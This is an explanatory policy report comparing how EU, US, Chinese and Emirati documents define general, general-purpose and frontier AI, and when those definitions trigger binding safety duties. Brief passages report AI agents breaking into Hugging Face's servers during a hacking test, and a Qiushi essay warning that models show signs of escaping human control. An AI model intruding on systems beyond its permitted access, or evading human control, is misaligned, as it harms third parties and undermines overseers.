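# How national AI strategies define general intelligence, and what safety duties follow

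## The words, the documents and what turns a definition into a duty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed official definition. Governments use the term, along with "general-purpose AI", "frontier AI" and "Super Intelligence", in national strategies, ministerial papers, executive orders and laws. Some of these texts impose duties, so a company whose product fits the term must test it, report accidents or submit to inspection. Others only state an ambition, sometimes with a promise of research money. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know the terms and what each kind of document can legally do, and to check what the text requires beyond the definition.

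### From AI to superintelligence

Artificial intelligence covers any computer system that does work that would otherwise require human thought, from a spam filter to a chess program. Most of these systems do one thing, but a general-purpose AI model does many, and companies can build it into many products. The term entered law through the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

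The word "model" also affects who has to comply. A model is the trained core, whose internal numbers stay fixed after training; a system adds the interface and other parts through which people use it. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of places that host no leading AI developer, points out that an obligation on a model falls on the company that built it, while an obligation on a system can reach a business that only deploys someone else's model.

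Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, once more capable models appear. Legislators who want a fixed threshold tend to base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

Definitions of AGI are based on a different measure, how a machine compares with people, so they must specify which people, which tasks and what margin.

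OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economies already put a price on work, so this definition offers at least something to measure. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, see two weaknesses. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. And a system must be deployed before it can realise any economic value, so a legal or ethical obstacle to its release would count against its intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, add that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most", though they adopt a similar definition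 themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), has since restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles*, without repeating the definition.

A cognitive definition measures mental abilities directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of intelligence testing, to divide cognition into ten domains such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain is worth 10%, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their scores illustrate the effect of equal weighting. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A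 system that can learn nothing lasting from experience could therefore still reach 90%. Whether that is close to AGI depends on what the score is used for.

Morris and colleagues define levels of general intelligence rather than a single threshold. They grade a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled human or does somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", requires outperforming every human, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as "Emerging AGI".

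"Levels of AGI" also places other people's definitions on its ladder, which is perhaps its most useful contribution. Several older definitions fall at "Competent", while OpenAI's falls at "Virtuoso". Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one compares it with the median skilled adult and the other with someone close to the top of the profession.

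The median depends on who is counted. The 2023 ladder compares a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose competes only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A machine that writes clumsy Portuguese might score below the median of Portuguese speakers but far above the median of a general sample, because most people in that sample write no Portuguese.

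Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the threshold also varies by author. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets it above large collectives of experts, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go but does nothing else, does not come close to qualifying. In the United States, the federal government has required the name "Super Intelligence" for everything the law already calls artificial intelligence since 29 September 2026, so the term in a federal document could refer to something as simple as software for sorting applications.

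The definition of AGI affects policy advice well before lawyers are involved. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 war games in which participants' advice varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. They also warn that dangerous abilities, such as in hacking or biology, may arrive in systems that nobody would call generally intelligent. For that reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tying policy to specific abilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, fully autonomous AI research) rather than to AGI.

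### What each kind of document can do

A national strategy sets out what a government hopes to achieve, and an action plan usually adds tasks, dates and responsible ministries. Neither creates obligations for a private company. Schwab and colleagues group both with white papers in a class they call the "strategy scaffold". They expect other kinds of document to direct someone to act, but not these.

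Ministerial guidance addresses companies more directly. In it, a ministry or regulator explains how it would like people to behave, usually with the verb "should". This is soft law, which no court or regulator can enforce directly, but it can have indirect legal force. Under a comply-or-explain rule, an organisation that departs from the guidance has to give its reasons. Under the EU's AI Act, a company may cite its adherence to a code of practice as evidence that it meets its obligations under the act.

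Executive orders cause more confusion because they are binding, but often only on the government. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page explains that the US president writes them to officials of the executive branch, who must then take or stop some action. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, gives the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, 60 days to expand the recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. But Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order only "encourages" companies that build advanced models to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, but the length of access matters less than the fact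 that the order does not require it.

A statute, passed by a legislature, can apply to private companies and create a regulator with powers over them. So can the detailed rules that a government makes under a statute, whatever those rules are called. Schwab and colleagues generally class executive orders and decrees as soft law, but they count South Korea's Enforcement Decree on AI as hard law because it was made under an act of parliament. Even a strictly worded bill binds nobody until it passes and takes effect.

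A document's type limits how binding its text can be but does not determine it. A statute can be full of "may" and "endeavour to", while strategies often use "must". Schwab and colleagues therefore record a document's legal form separately from the force of its verbs. They acknowledge that their method captures what a text requires, but cannot show whether anyone complies or whether firms treat a recommendation from a powerful ministry as an order.

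### Five questions, and five ways into scope

We can work out what any of these texts does in practice by asking what term it uses, what test decides whether a system falls under that term, whom it addresses, what that party must do, and who can enforce it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and makes a promise about the company's own conduct. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and its concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It names nobody to judge whether that point has been reached and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI is also free to revise its principles, although Altman promises to be open about any change. The promise is more specific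 than much of what governments write, but nobody outside the company has a stated power to enforce it.

Everything after the scoping test depends on it. Schwab and colleagues code five ways a text can bring a system into scope.

| Way into scope | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The system matches a written description | The EU's wording on models that do a wide range of distinct tasks |
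| Quantitative threshold | A measured quantity passes a stated number | California's 10^26 training operations |
| Context of use | Someone uses the system in a certain setting or for a certain purpose | An invented rule for any AI that helps a judge decide cases |
| Designation | A public authority formally names the system | An invented register of covered models, which a regulator keeps |
| Type of output | The system produces a certain kind of content | An invented labelling rule for AI-made video |

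These ways of deciding which AI a rule covers differ in who learns that the rule applies, and when. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it will cross a threshold. Under designation, it may not know until it receives a letter. Where coverage depends on context of use, the customer knows whether the rule applies, and the developer may never find out. A rule based on video output would cover a small program that makes cartoon clips but not a far more capable model that writes only text. The EU's AI Act combines a description, a threshold and a power of designation.

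Compute thresholds, which look the most exact, are a little deceptive. Schwab and colleagues class them as "capability-based" tests, although they only count operations. Sarma and colleagues grant that such inputs are comparatively easy to observe and administer, but the same amount of compute does not always produce the same ability, developers can train to just under the line, and the figures are often company secrets. A description avoids these faults and can cover a model that nobody foresaw, but every doubtful case leads to an argument.

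Laboratories' definitions of AGI would need work before they could serve as any of these kinds of scoping test. OpenAI's is a description that contains two vague words. Hendrycks and colleagues' score looks like a threshold, but people must assess its tasks by hand, so a law would have to say whose assessment counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, notes that the ladder has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or benchmarks, and that certification remains tied to the laboratory that wrote it. A legislature that adopted the ladder unchanged would let a company that builds the models help decide which of them the law covers.

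### Repairing a clause that binds nobody

Suppose a parliament passes an act with a single operative sentence:

> Artificial general intelligence must be safe.

It has a term and a "must", and the document is a statute. It still binds no one. No developer can tell whether its model counts, and the sentence does not mention developers anyway. The drafter might begin with a test:

> In this act, "artificial general intelligence" means any AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations.

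A company's own records now settle whether a model meets the definition. The term also no longer has its ordinary meaning, since it covers a model that took a lot of compute but is bad at most human tasks, and excludes a very capable one that took little. That may be poor policy, but a court would apply the definition in the act, not the one in the dictionary. The definition does not yet impose a duty on anyone.

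> A company that trains artificial general intelligence must make it safe.

The drafter could have picked the hospital that uses the model, or a ministry, and the cost would have moved accordingly. With the developer as addressee the clause creates what lawyers would recognise as a developer duty, though a feeble one, since a company could announce that its model is safe and go home. "Safe" needs replacing with an act that somebody can check:

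> The company must test whether the model can help a user attack a power grid, and must send the results to the AI Inspectorate at least 30 days before releasing the model.

This version would satisfy Schwab and colleagues' criterion for an evaluation provision, which is that the text directs an identified party to measure something and identifies what. An annual audit fails that criterion if the drafter leaves open what the auditor examines. For a reporting duty they look for an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. The clause has the Inspectorate, the planned release and the 30 days. A company that sends nothing still suffers nothing, so the drafter adds one more sentence:

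> The Inspectorate may fine a company that fails to do this, and may forbid the release of the model.

At this point the clause binds a company, provided the act is in force and the Inspectorate can enforce it against that company. The second condition is a serious limitation for most countries, because they have to govern models that foreign companies build. In a national strategy, the same wording would be only a proposal for a law. The term "artificial general intelligence" is now just a label, and replacing it throughout with "covered model" would not change any company's duties.

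## General intelligence as a development goal in China

Chinese officials use one term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), for two things that English distinguishes. Its first two characters, 通用, mean "general" in the sense of serving many purposes, so the term can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". AGI has to match human abilities, whereas companies have sold general-purpose AI for years and the EU already has a legal category for it. The choice of translation can therefore affect whether an English reader thinks China wants a machine with human abilities or better chatbots.

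### Two sentences, each in two translations

In late April 2023 the Politburo, the 24-member body at the top of the Communist Party, used the term in the published summary of a meeting. The South China Morning Post reported a call to "attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence". *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide's post for the research organisation GovAI, instead uses "general artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether the Politburo meant AGI. *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the same wording as Heide but discusses the sentence as a statement about AGI.

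The term appeared again in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Stanford University project, contains both translations. Johanna Costigan, a writer, translates the passage as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute interprets it to mean that the government is exploring the development of AGI.

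| Chinese text | Read as "general-purpose AI" | Read as "artificial general intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo, 2023: 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Take the growth of versatile models seriously | Take the attempt to match human ability seriously |
| Five-year plan, 2026: 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Try different ways of developing versatile models | Look for a route to a machine that matches people |

The plan's context supports both readings. In the next sentence the government promises to develop 通用 large models alongside models for particular industries, and there the word can only mean "general-purpose". But general-purpose models are already on sale, so there would be no need to explore pathways to them, and Costigan takes "pathways" to signal a goal some years off. Chinese writers also use the term where only AGI makes sense. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary about who is to blame if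 AI escapes control, uses it for the technology that Elon Musk fears humans could no longer control once somebody achieves it.

The closest thing to an official definition is a loose one that Heide found in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, which explained the Politburo's term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The definition gives no required level for any of the four qualities and no comparison with people. Depending on how much creativity is required, it could include the chatbots of 2023 or exclude everything built since.

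In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant first argues for translating the plan's phrase as "general-purpose" AI but later calls it ambiguous. The phrase does seem ambiguous, and "general AI" is probably the safest translation because it doesn't commit to either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI".

### What the development documents pay for

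China's national AI policy referred to general artificial intelligence before today's chatbots appeared. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as a research subject (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The Jamestown Foundation, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, takes the phrase as evidence that generalisable intelligence was a core research target from the outset.

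The phrase is weak evidence for that, because it names a topic in mathematics and "general" in the Chinese could equally describe the mathematical models. Heide notes that the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. The plan's main targets concern industry, and China could meet them all without building AGI. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* page, China was to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth a trillion yuan.

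Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the current five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the Jamestown Foundation found the same Chinese characters in a State Council plan from nine years earlier, so Trivium can be right only if the term meant something less ambitious then.

The Politburo's 2023 sentence had more immediate effects. In ChinaTalk's view, it was the first use of the phrase in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping, the Party's leader. The sentence came with no budget or target, but within weeks Beijing's municipal government had published measures to promote general AI and a plan for industry partnerships.

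In the two documents Heide describes, city officials called the need for computing power "urgent". American-led export controls had probably made the shortage worse. The officials planned to link Alibaba's cloud business with the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, subsidise computing for developers and draw extra capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Teams training large models in the city would apparently get priority. The city would also supply training data through a partnership with nine founding members and a trading platform, and it would support research on reasoning and on systems that act autonomously. Both documents have general AI in their titles, but the computing power and data go to teams that train large models, so an applicant has little to gain from arguing about how close its model comes to human ability.

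The State Council's main AI policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), does not use the term "general intelligence". The policy, usually known as the "AI Plus" opinions, is about putting AI into factories, farms, schools, hospitals and government offices. It sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

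These targets measure how widely people use AI, which has little to do with how capable it is. A phone assistant that books train tickets would count toward the 90% target, but a far more capable model inside a laboratory would not. The State Council promises investment, government purchasing and support for chips and very large computing clusters, though it names no sums. It addresses the opinions to provincial governments and ministries, which write their own versions. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (Chongqing Municipal Government, 重庆市人民政府, 2026), repeats the 90% figure and adds a target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

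The five-year plan mentions general AI again, but only in half a sentence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another DigiChina contributor, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the previous one. Costigan adds that the government's annual work report for 2026 omits AGI. Under the five-year plan, officials are to "accelerate" breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technology but only to "explore" pathways to general AI. The plan does not define this task or set a date or budget for it. Its computing measures, such as leasing and public purchase of computing services, are for AI as a whole rather than general AI specifically.

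One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects the half-sentence to matter more than this, because the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on the priorities in five-year plans. That is a fair point, but officials can demonstrate adoption or industrial output much more easily than progress along a pathway. Companies can also benefit from the incentives that Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes for DigiChina without making any progress towards AGI. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in public purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

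### What triggers a safety duty

The most important binding rules for Chinese chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Heide finds the same criterion in Beijing's general AI measures and explains it as the ability to influence public opinion at scale.

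General intelligence plays no part in this scoping test. A mediocre chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people needs an assessment, while a model used only for its developer's internal research falls outside the Interim Measures, however capable it is. This gap matters because accidents can happen during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that this happened inside a private research environment, before the stage when the American government carries out its voluntary checks. A duty that begins when a company offers a service to the public would also have begun too late to cover the incident.

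The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, covers far more kinds of risk, including loss of human control, but it is not legally binding. It classifies risks and recommends countermeasures for all kinds of AI, so developers do not have to decide whether their models are generally intelligent.

At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. According to Zhou (周, 2026) in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, a newspaper report of the event, companies would get transition periods before new requirements apply. They could also test products under supervision in "regulatory sandboxes", which would have procedures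 for entering and leaving. Officials would review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit.

Wang said that the authorities would push developers and operators to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Judged against the reporting clause in the last section, this is far from a duty. Companies know that it is aimed at them, but Wang did not define an incident or set a deadline or penalty. In Zhou's account, Wang also speaks only of artificial intelligence, never of general AI. The news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), reports a view that the plans are one of the world's most comprehensive frameworks for AI safety. That view is premature, since Caixin (财新网), in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted the next day that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

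The five-year plan gives some idea of how regulators may use such a law. It endorses "trigger-based regulation", which Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum. Regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. Zhang argues that this tolerance helped China's internet companies to grow and that officials have taken a similar approach to generative AI, although the sharp swings that follow can frighten investors. The approach works better for problems that become visible while they are still small, such as a misleading advertisement, than for loss of control, which might be impossible to correct by the time anyone notices it.

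### The warning in *Qiushi*

Two weeks after the press conference, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) described the same danger in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints". The essay also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, which could even threaten human survival.

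The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. In much of the rest, Qing Yuan discusses the gap between rich and poor countries and complains about unnamed states that impose export controls. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control at all times, but proposes that governments begin cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not define a frontier model or use the term 通用人工智能.

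An essay in *Qiushi* cannot bind companies, but it can show officials what the Party's editors consider acceptable to say. For comparison, Zhong Yan's July commentary, which *Qiushi*'s website published after the Hugging Face intrusion, attributed its most alarming claims to foreigners. It cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% probability that AI will escape control completely, and Musk's claim that AI threatens human survival. It also cited the objection of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that people were projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan concluded only that more and more people regarded the risk as real.

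By November Qing Yuan was asserting the danger directly, without including a sceptic's reply. Eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted the part of the essay containing the warning. It appeared on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) under the website's own name, so the editors were evidently comfortable with the warning.

It is harder to judge how far the leadership shares the view. Zhong Yan and Qing Yuan use almost the same formula about legal, monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI under human control, and Chatham House reports that Xi called for such control in Shanghai in July, so that part is clearly the leadership's line. Qing Yuan quotes Xi several times but does not attribute to Xi the claim that frontier models are already slipping their constraints, and the essay lists no office or institution for its author. Chatham House also reads Beijing's talk of safety partly as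 competition, since China wants its new World AI Cooperation Organization to counterbalance American influence over global rules. This is a reason to doubt that the warning will lead to strict rules at home, though the warning may still be sincere.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), also from November 2026, does define frontier AI. According to a note, it does not represent the position of any country or institution, though readers could easily mistake it for Beijing's official position. Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge jointly lead the programme that produced it. Its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and several European researchers.

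The definition covers models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents and robots that run on them. It sets no fixed threshold for training compute. A model that excels only at designing proteins could therefore be frontier AI, but it would not be general AI in either translation. The writing group is more tentative than Qing Yuan about catastrophic risk because it thinks the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, against capability thresholds set in advance.

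### Two sets of documents, one planning agency

Judging only by their wording, China's development and security documents look disconnected. The State Council and the city governments promote general AI, or simply AI, while regulators impose duties based on public influence. This is consistent with Costigan's reading of the five-year plan, in which the government steers companies towards present uses of AI and leaves AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers.

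However, there is a good case that China pairs the development of general AI with safety measures. In a single sentence in 2023, the Politburo asked officials to develop general AI and to prevent risks. Beijing's municipal measures on general AI combine subsidised computing with security assessments, and the city also wanted independent testing and more research on "intent alignment", which means making models do what people intend. The AI Plus opinions end with improvements to assessment and filing. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an account by the state news agency Xinhua of a session that Xi chaired, covers both development and supervision, and reports that Xi called for new laws and risk monitoring. The five-year plan covers filing and safety assessment two chapters after general AI.

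The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI Plus, and an NDRC official announced the faster legislation. The agency that has to get AI agents to 90% adoption is therefore also helping to decide how strictly to regulate them, which does not necessarily benefit safety.

The Jamestown Foundation goes further and argues that Chinese leaders have always treated AI as both a tool for upgrading industry and a frontier project, with AGI as a critical objective. If so, the rules for ordinary chatbots already apply to AGI development, because the same companies build both from the same models. But the Interim Measures cover only models released to the public, so developers can receive the subsidies before release without being subject to those rules.

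The planned law could close that gap, and its drafters will need a test for which models it covers. The existing test measures influence over the public, so extending it to unreleased models would make little sense. A capability test like the World Internet Conference's would fit better, but someone would have to set the threshold that its definition leaves open. The drafters could also write 通用人工智能 into the law, a term that can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". Chinese judges would then have to decide whether the duty applies to every company with a versatile chatbot or only to one whose system can match a person.

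## Investment and adoption goals in the Gulf strategies

*Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), published by the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), defines general AI in its glossary as a machine that can perform "any intellectual, physical, and even emotional task that a human being could". The definition is in English, so readers avoid the translation problem that the Chinese documents pose. It imposes no duties, and the UAE's targets concern how much AI the country attracts and uses. The rules that can cost a company money come from data protection and banking supervision, and they apply regardless of how close a system comes to human ability.

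The UAE is the only Gulf state among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, so its documents are the easiest in the region to compare with those of other countries.

### The UAE's definitions

Schwab and colleagues count four Emirati definitions of general-purpose AI or a narrower class such as generative AI, none of which has more force than soft law. The documents they name as containing definitions include the 2025 white paper and a Central Bank guidance note issued in February 2026.

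The white paper has a foreword by the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, and records a round table at the World Governments Summit, an annual conference in the UAE. Its glossary defines a foundation model as one that "can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks", and generative AI as models "specifically intended to produce new digital material", such as text or software. Both definitions cover today's chatbots. The definition of general AI is stricter than those in OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. It requires a machine to do "any" task rather than most, including physical and emotional ones, so one that surpassed every scientist but could not lay bricks would not qualify.

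The white paper imposes no duties. But the delegates at the round table agreed that it was more practical to legislate on how people use AI than on what goes into a model, because nobody could explain a model's answer beyond pointing to its training data. Much of what the UAE has done since fits this approach.

The Central Bank's definition has more practical effect. According to Hadef & Partners (2026), a law firm, it covers generative AI and large language models, so a bank that uses a chatbot knows the guidance applies. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other four financial-sector documents in their sample defines the systems it covers.

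### Strategy, charter and foreign policy

The UAE announced its national AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed the world's first minister for AI the same year. The OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025) page lists eight objectives for the period to 2031. Seven are about growth: a reputation as an AI destination, stronger priority sectors, a fertile business environment, AI in government services, trained workers, research, and the data and infrastructure to become a "test bed" for AI. The other is strong governance and effective regulation. The OECD records no evaluation of the strategy, so it is hard to tell how much work has gone into the governance objective.

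*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* has twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight. Under safety, the government promises that all AI systems will meet "the highest safety standards" and encourages people to modify or remove systems that pose risks. It does not identify the standards or who decides whether a system is risky. The principle of "peaceful coexistence with AI" is only a general wish that technology should not compromise human security or fundamental rights, although its name sounds like a response to superintelligence. The last principle is compliance with treaties and existing laws, so companies have to look outside the charter for their obligations.

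The UAE's International Stance on AI Policy, titled *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) in English, extends the charter to diplomacy. In it, the government calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments verify compliance with ethical standards and deal with violations. This resembles a testing duty, but the government doesn't specify who would be bound by it, when it would apply or what would be tested. The proposal also conflicts with the government's praise, in the same document, for its Technology Innovation Institute's decision to make Falcon, its flagship language model, open source. People who download an open model can modify it, so they could remove a checkpoint.

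The Emirati government cites its Cybersecurity Council and its membership in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which supports a G7 initiative on advanced AI, as evidence of its commitment to safety. Neither involves testing an Emirati model before release. The government also promises "significant investments" in high-performance computing and data centres but gives no sums or dates.

The most direct safety wording in any Emirati document is in the AI ministry's 2022 ethics guidelines. Schwab and colleagues found that the guidelines explicitly address loss of control, with provisions against systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. Of the 24 prohibitions in their sample that target what a system can do, rather than how somebody uses it, ten are Emirati. A developer could test for compliance with such prohibitions before release. But the ministry wrote its prohibitions as recommendations,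 and the guidelines are not binding.

### Half of government in two years

In April 2026 the UAE prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the goal as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The announcement gives no method for calculating the 50%, so an agent that renews parking permits might count as much as one that decides who receives a benefit.

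Over the same two years, ministers, directors general and their organisations face an assessment of their ability to adopt the change, their speed in implementing the new standards, their understanding of the new technology and their mastery of AI tools. None of these criteria measures safety. A minister who suspends a faulty agent for three months would score lower on speed and gain nothing on the other criteria, unless the assessors treat the decision as a sign of understanding.

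The government may still catch some failures, because it intends to introduce agents in phases, "based on continuous performance and impact assessment", and could count wrongful decisions or complaints as part of their impact. A month after the announcement, the cabinet gave every ministry and federal body an implementation team. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*, the minister or agency head leads the team, which also develops the metrics for its results. So people whose careers depend on fast adoption will help choose how to measure its success. The cabinet also plans to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI and its governance. This training should help them notice problems, but it gives them no power to stop a system.

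The plan also seems to conflict with earlier promises. In the charter, the government stresses the "irreplaceable value of human judgment". At Davos in January 2026, the cabinet's secretariat presented a white paper on using AI to make regulation. Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that the white paper treats AI as an assistant and leaves final authority to people. The government could resolve this by giving agents only routine work, but the April announcement contains no such limit.

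Banks receive more cautious instructions. *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, an article by Pinsent Masons, describes three levels of human involvement. A person can approve each decision, monitor the system and intervene when necessary, or stay out of the process. The Central Bank accepts the last arrangement only for "low-risk, non-material processes with appropriate controls in place". If ministries had to follow the same guidance, they could not let an agent refuse a residence permit by itself.

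### Rules with consequences

In a note that is formally only advice, the Central Bank asks financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI models, test them periodically for bias and unintended consequences, and explain AI-assisted decisions to customers in Arabic and English. Institutions remain responsible for AI they buy from others, which matters because the country buys most of its best models abroad. Schwab and colleagues add that the note calls for qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of outside AI providers every year. An expert who reviewed their findings said the guidance works like binding law in practice, because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

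Schwab and colleagues found binding Emirati provisions only in Regulation 10 of the *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own legal system. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) explains that the regulation covers any machine-based system that works at least partly on its own and can process personal data. It therefore covers a simple program that scores loan applicants, but not a far more capable model that never handles personal data.

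Most of the duties fall on the "deployer", which has authority over the system or benefits from its output, and the "operator", which runs it for the deployer. They must tell users what the system does with their data, keep a register of its uses and be able to show how it triggers human intervention when a result may be unfair. According to the DIFC's account, published by the Global Privacy Assembly (2024), a network of privacy regulators, a company must also determine before launch whether its system will do high-risk processing.

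High-risk commercial use brings stricter conditions, though lawyers and consultants describe them differently. Mayer Brown lists certification of the system "or" appointment of an Autonomous Systems Officer, who oversees risk and compliance, so either would apparently be enough. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* lists both as requirements. Waystone's reading is more plausible, because otherwise a company could avoid certification by appointing an officer.

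Regulation 10 also contains a limited rule about control. A system may set its own purposes only within principles that humans have defined, and human purposes prevail if the two conflict. Mayer Brown notes that these limits must be hard-coded. This suits conventional software better than language models, which learn most of their behaviour from data. A developer can program restrictions around a language model, but cannot write a list of permitted goals into it as they could with conventional software.

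According to Noqta (2026), a technology vendor, enforcement began in January 2026, with fines of roughly $25,000 to $50,000 per violation. Such fines could matter to a small broker but hardly to a large AI company. Until recently, the regulation's design principles covered ethics, fairness, transparency, security and accountability, but not safety. A second article by Hadef & Partners (2026) describes a proposal to add safety, including protection against physical harm. The consultation closed on 18 July 2026.

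### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and imported chips

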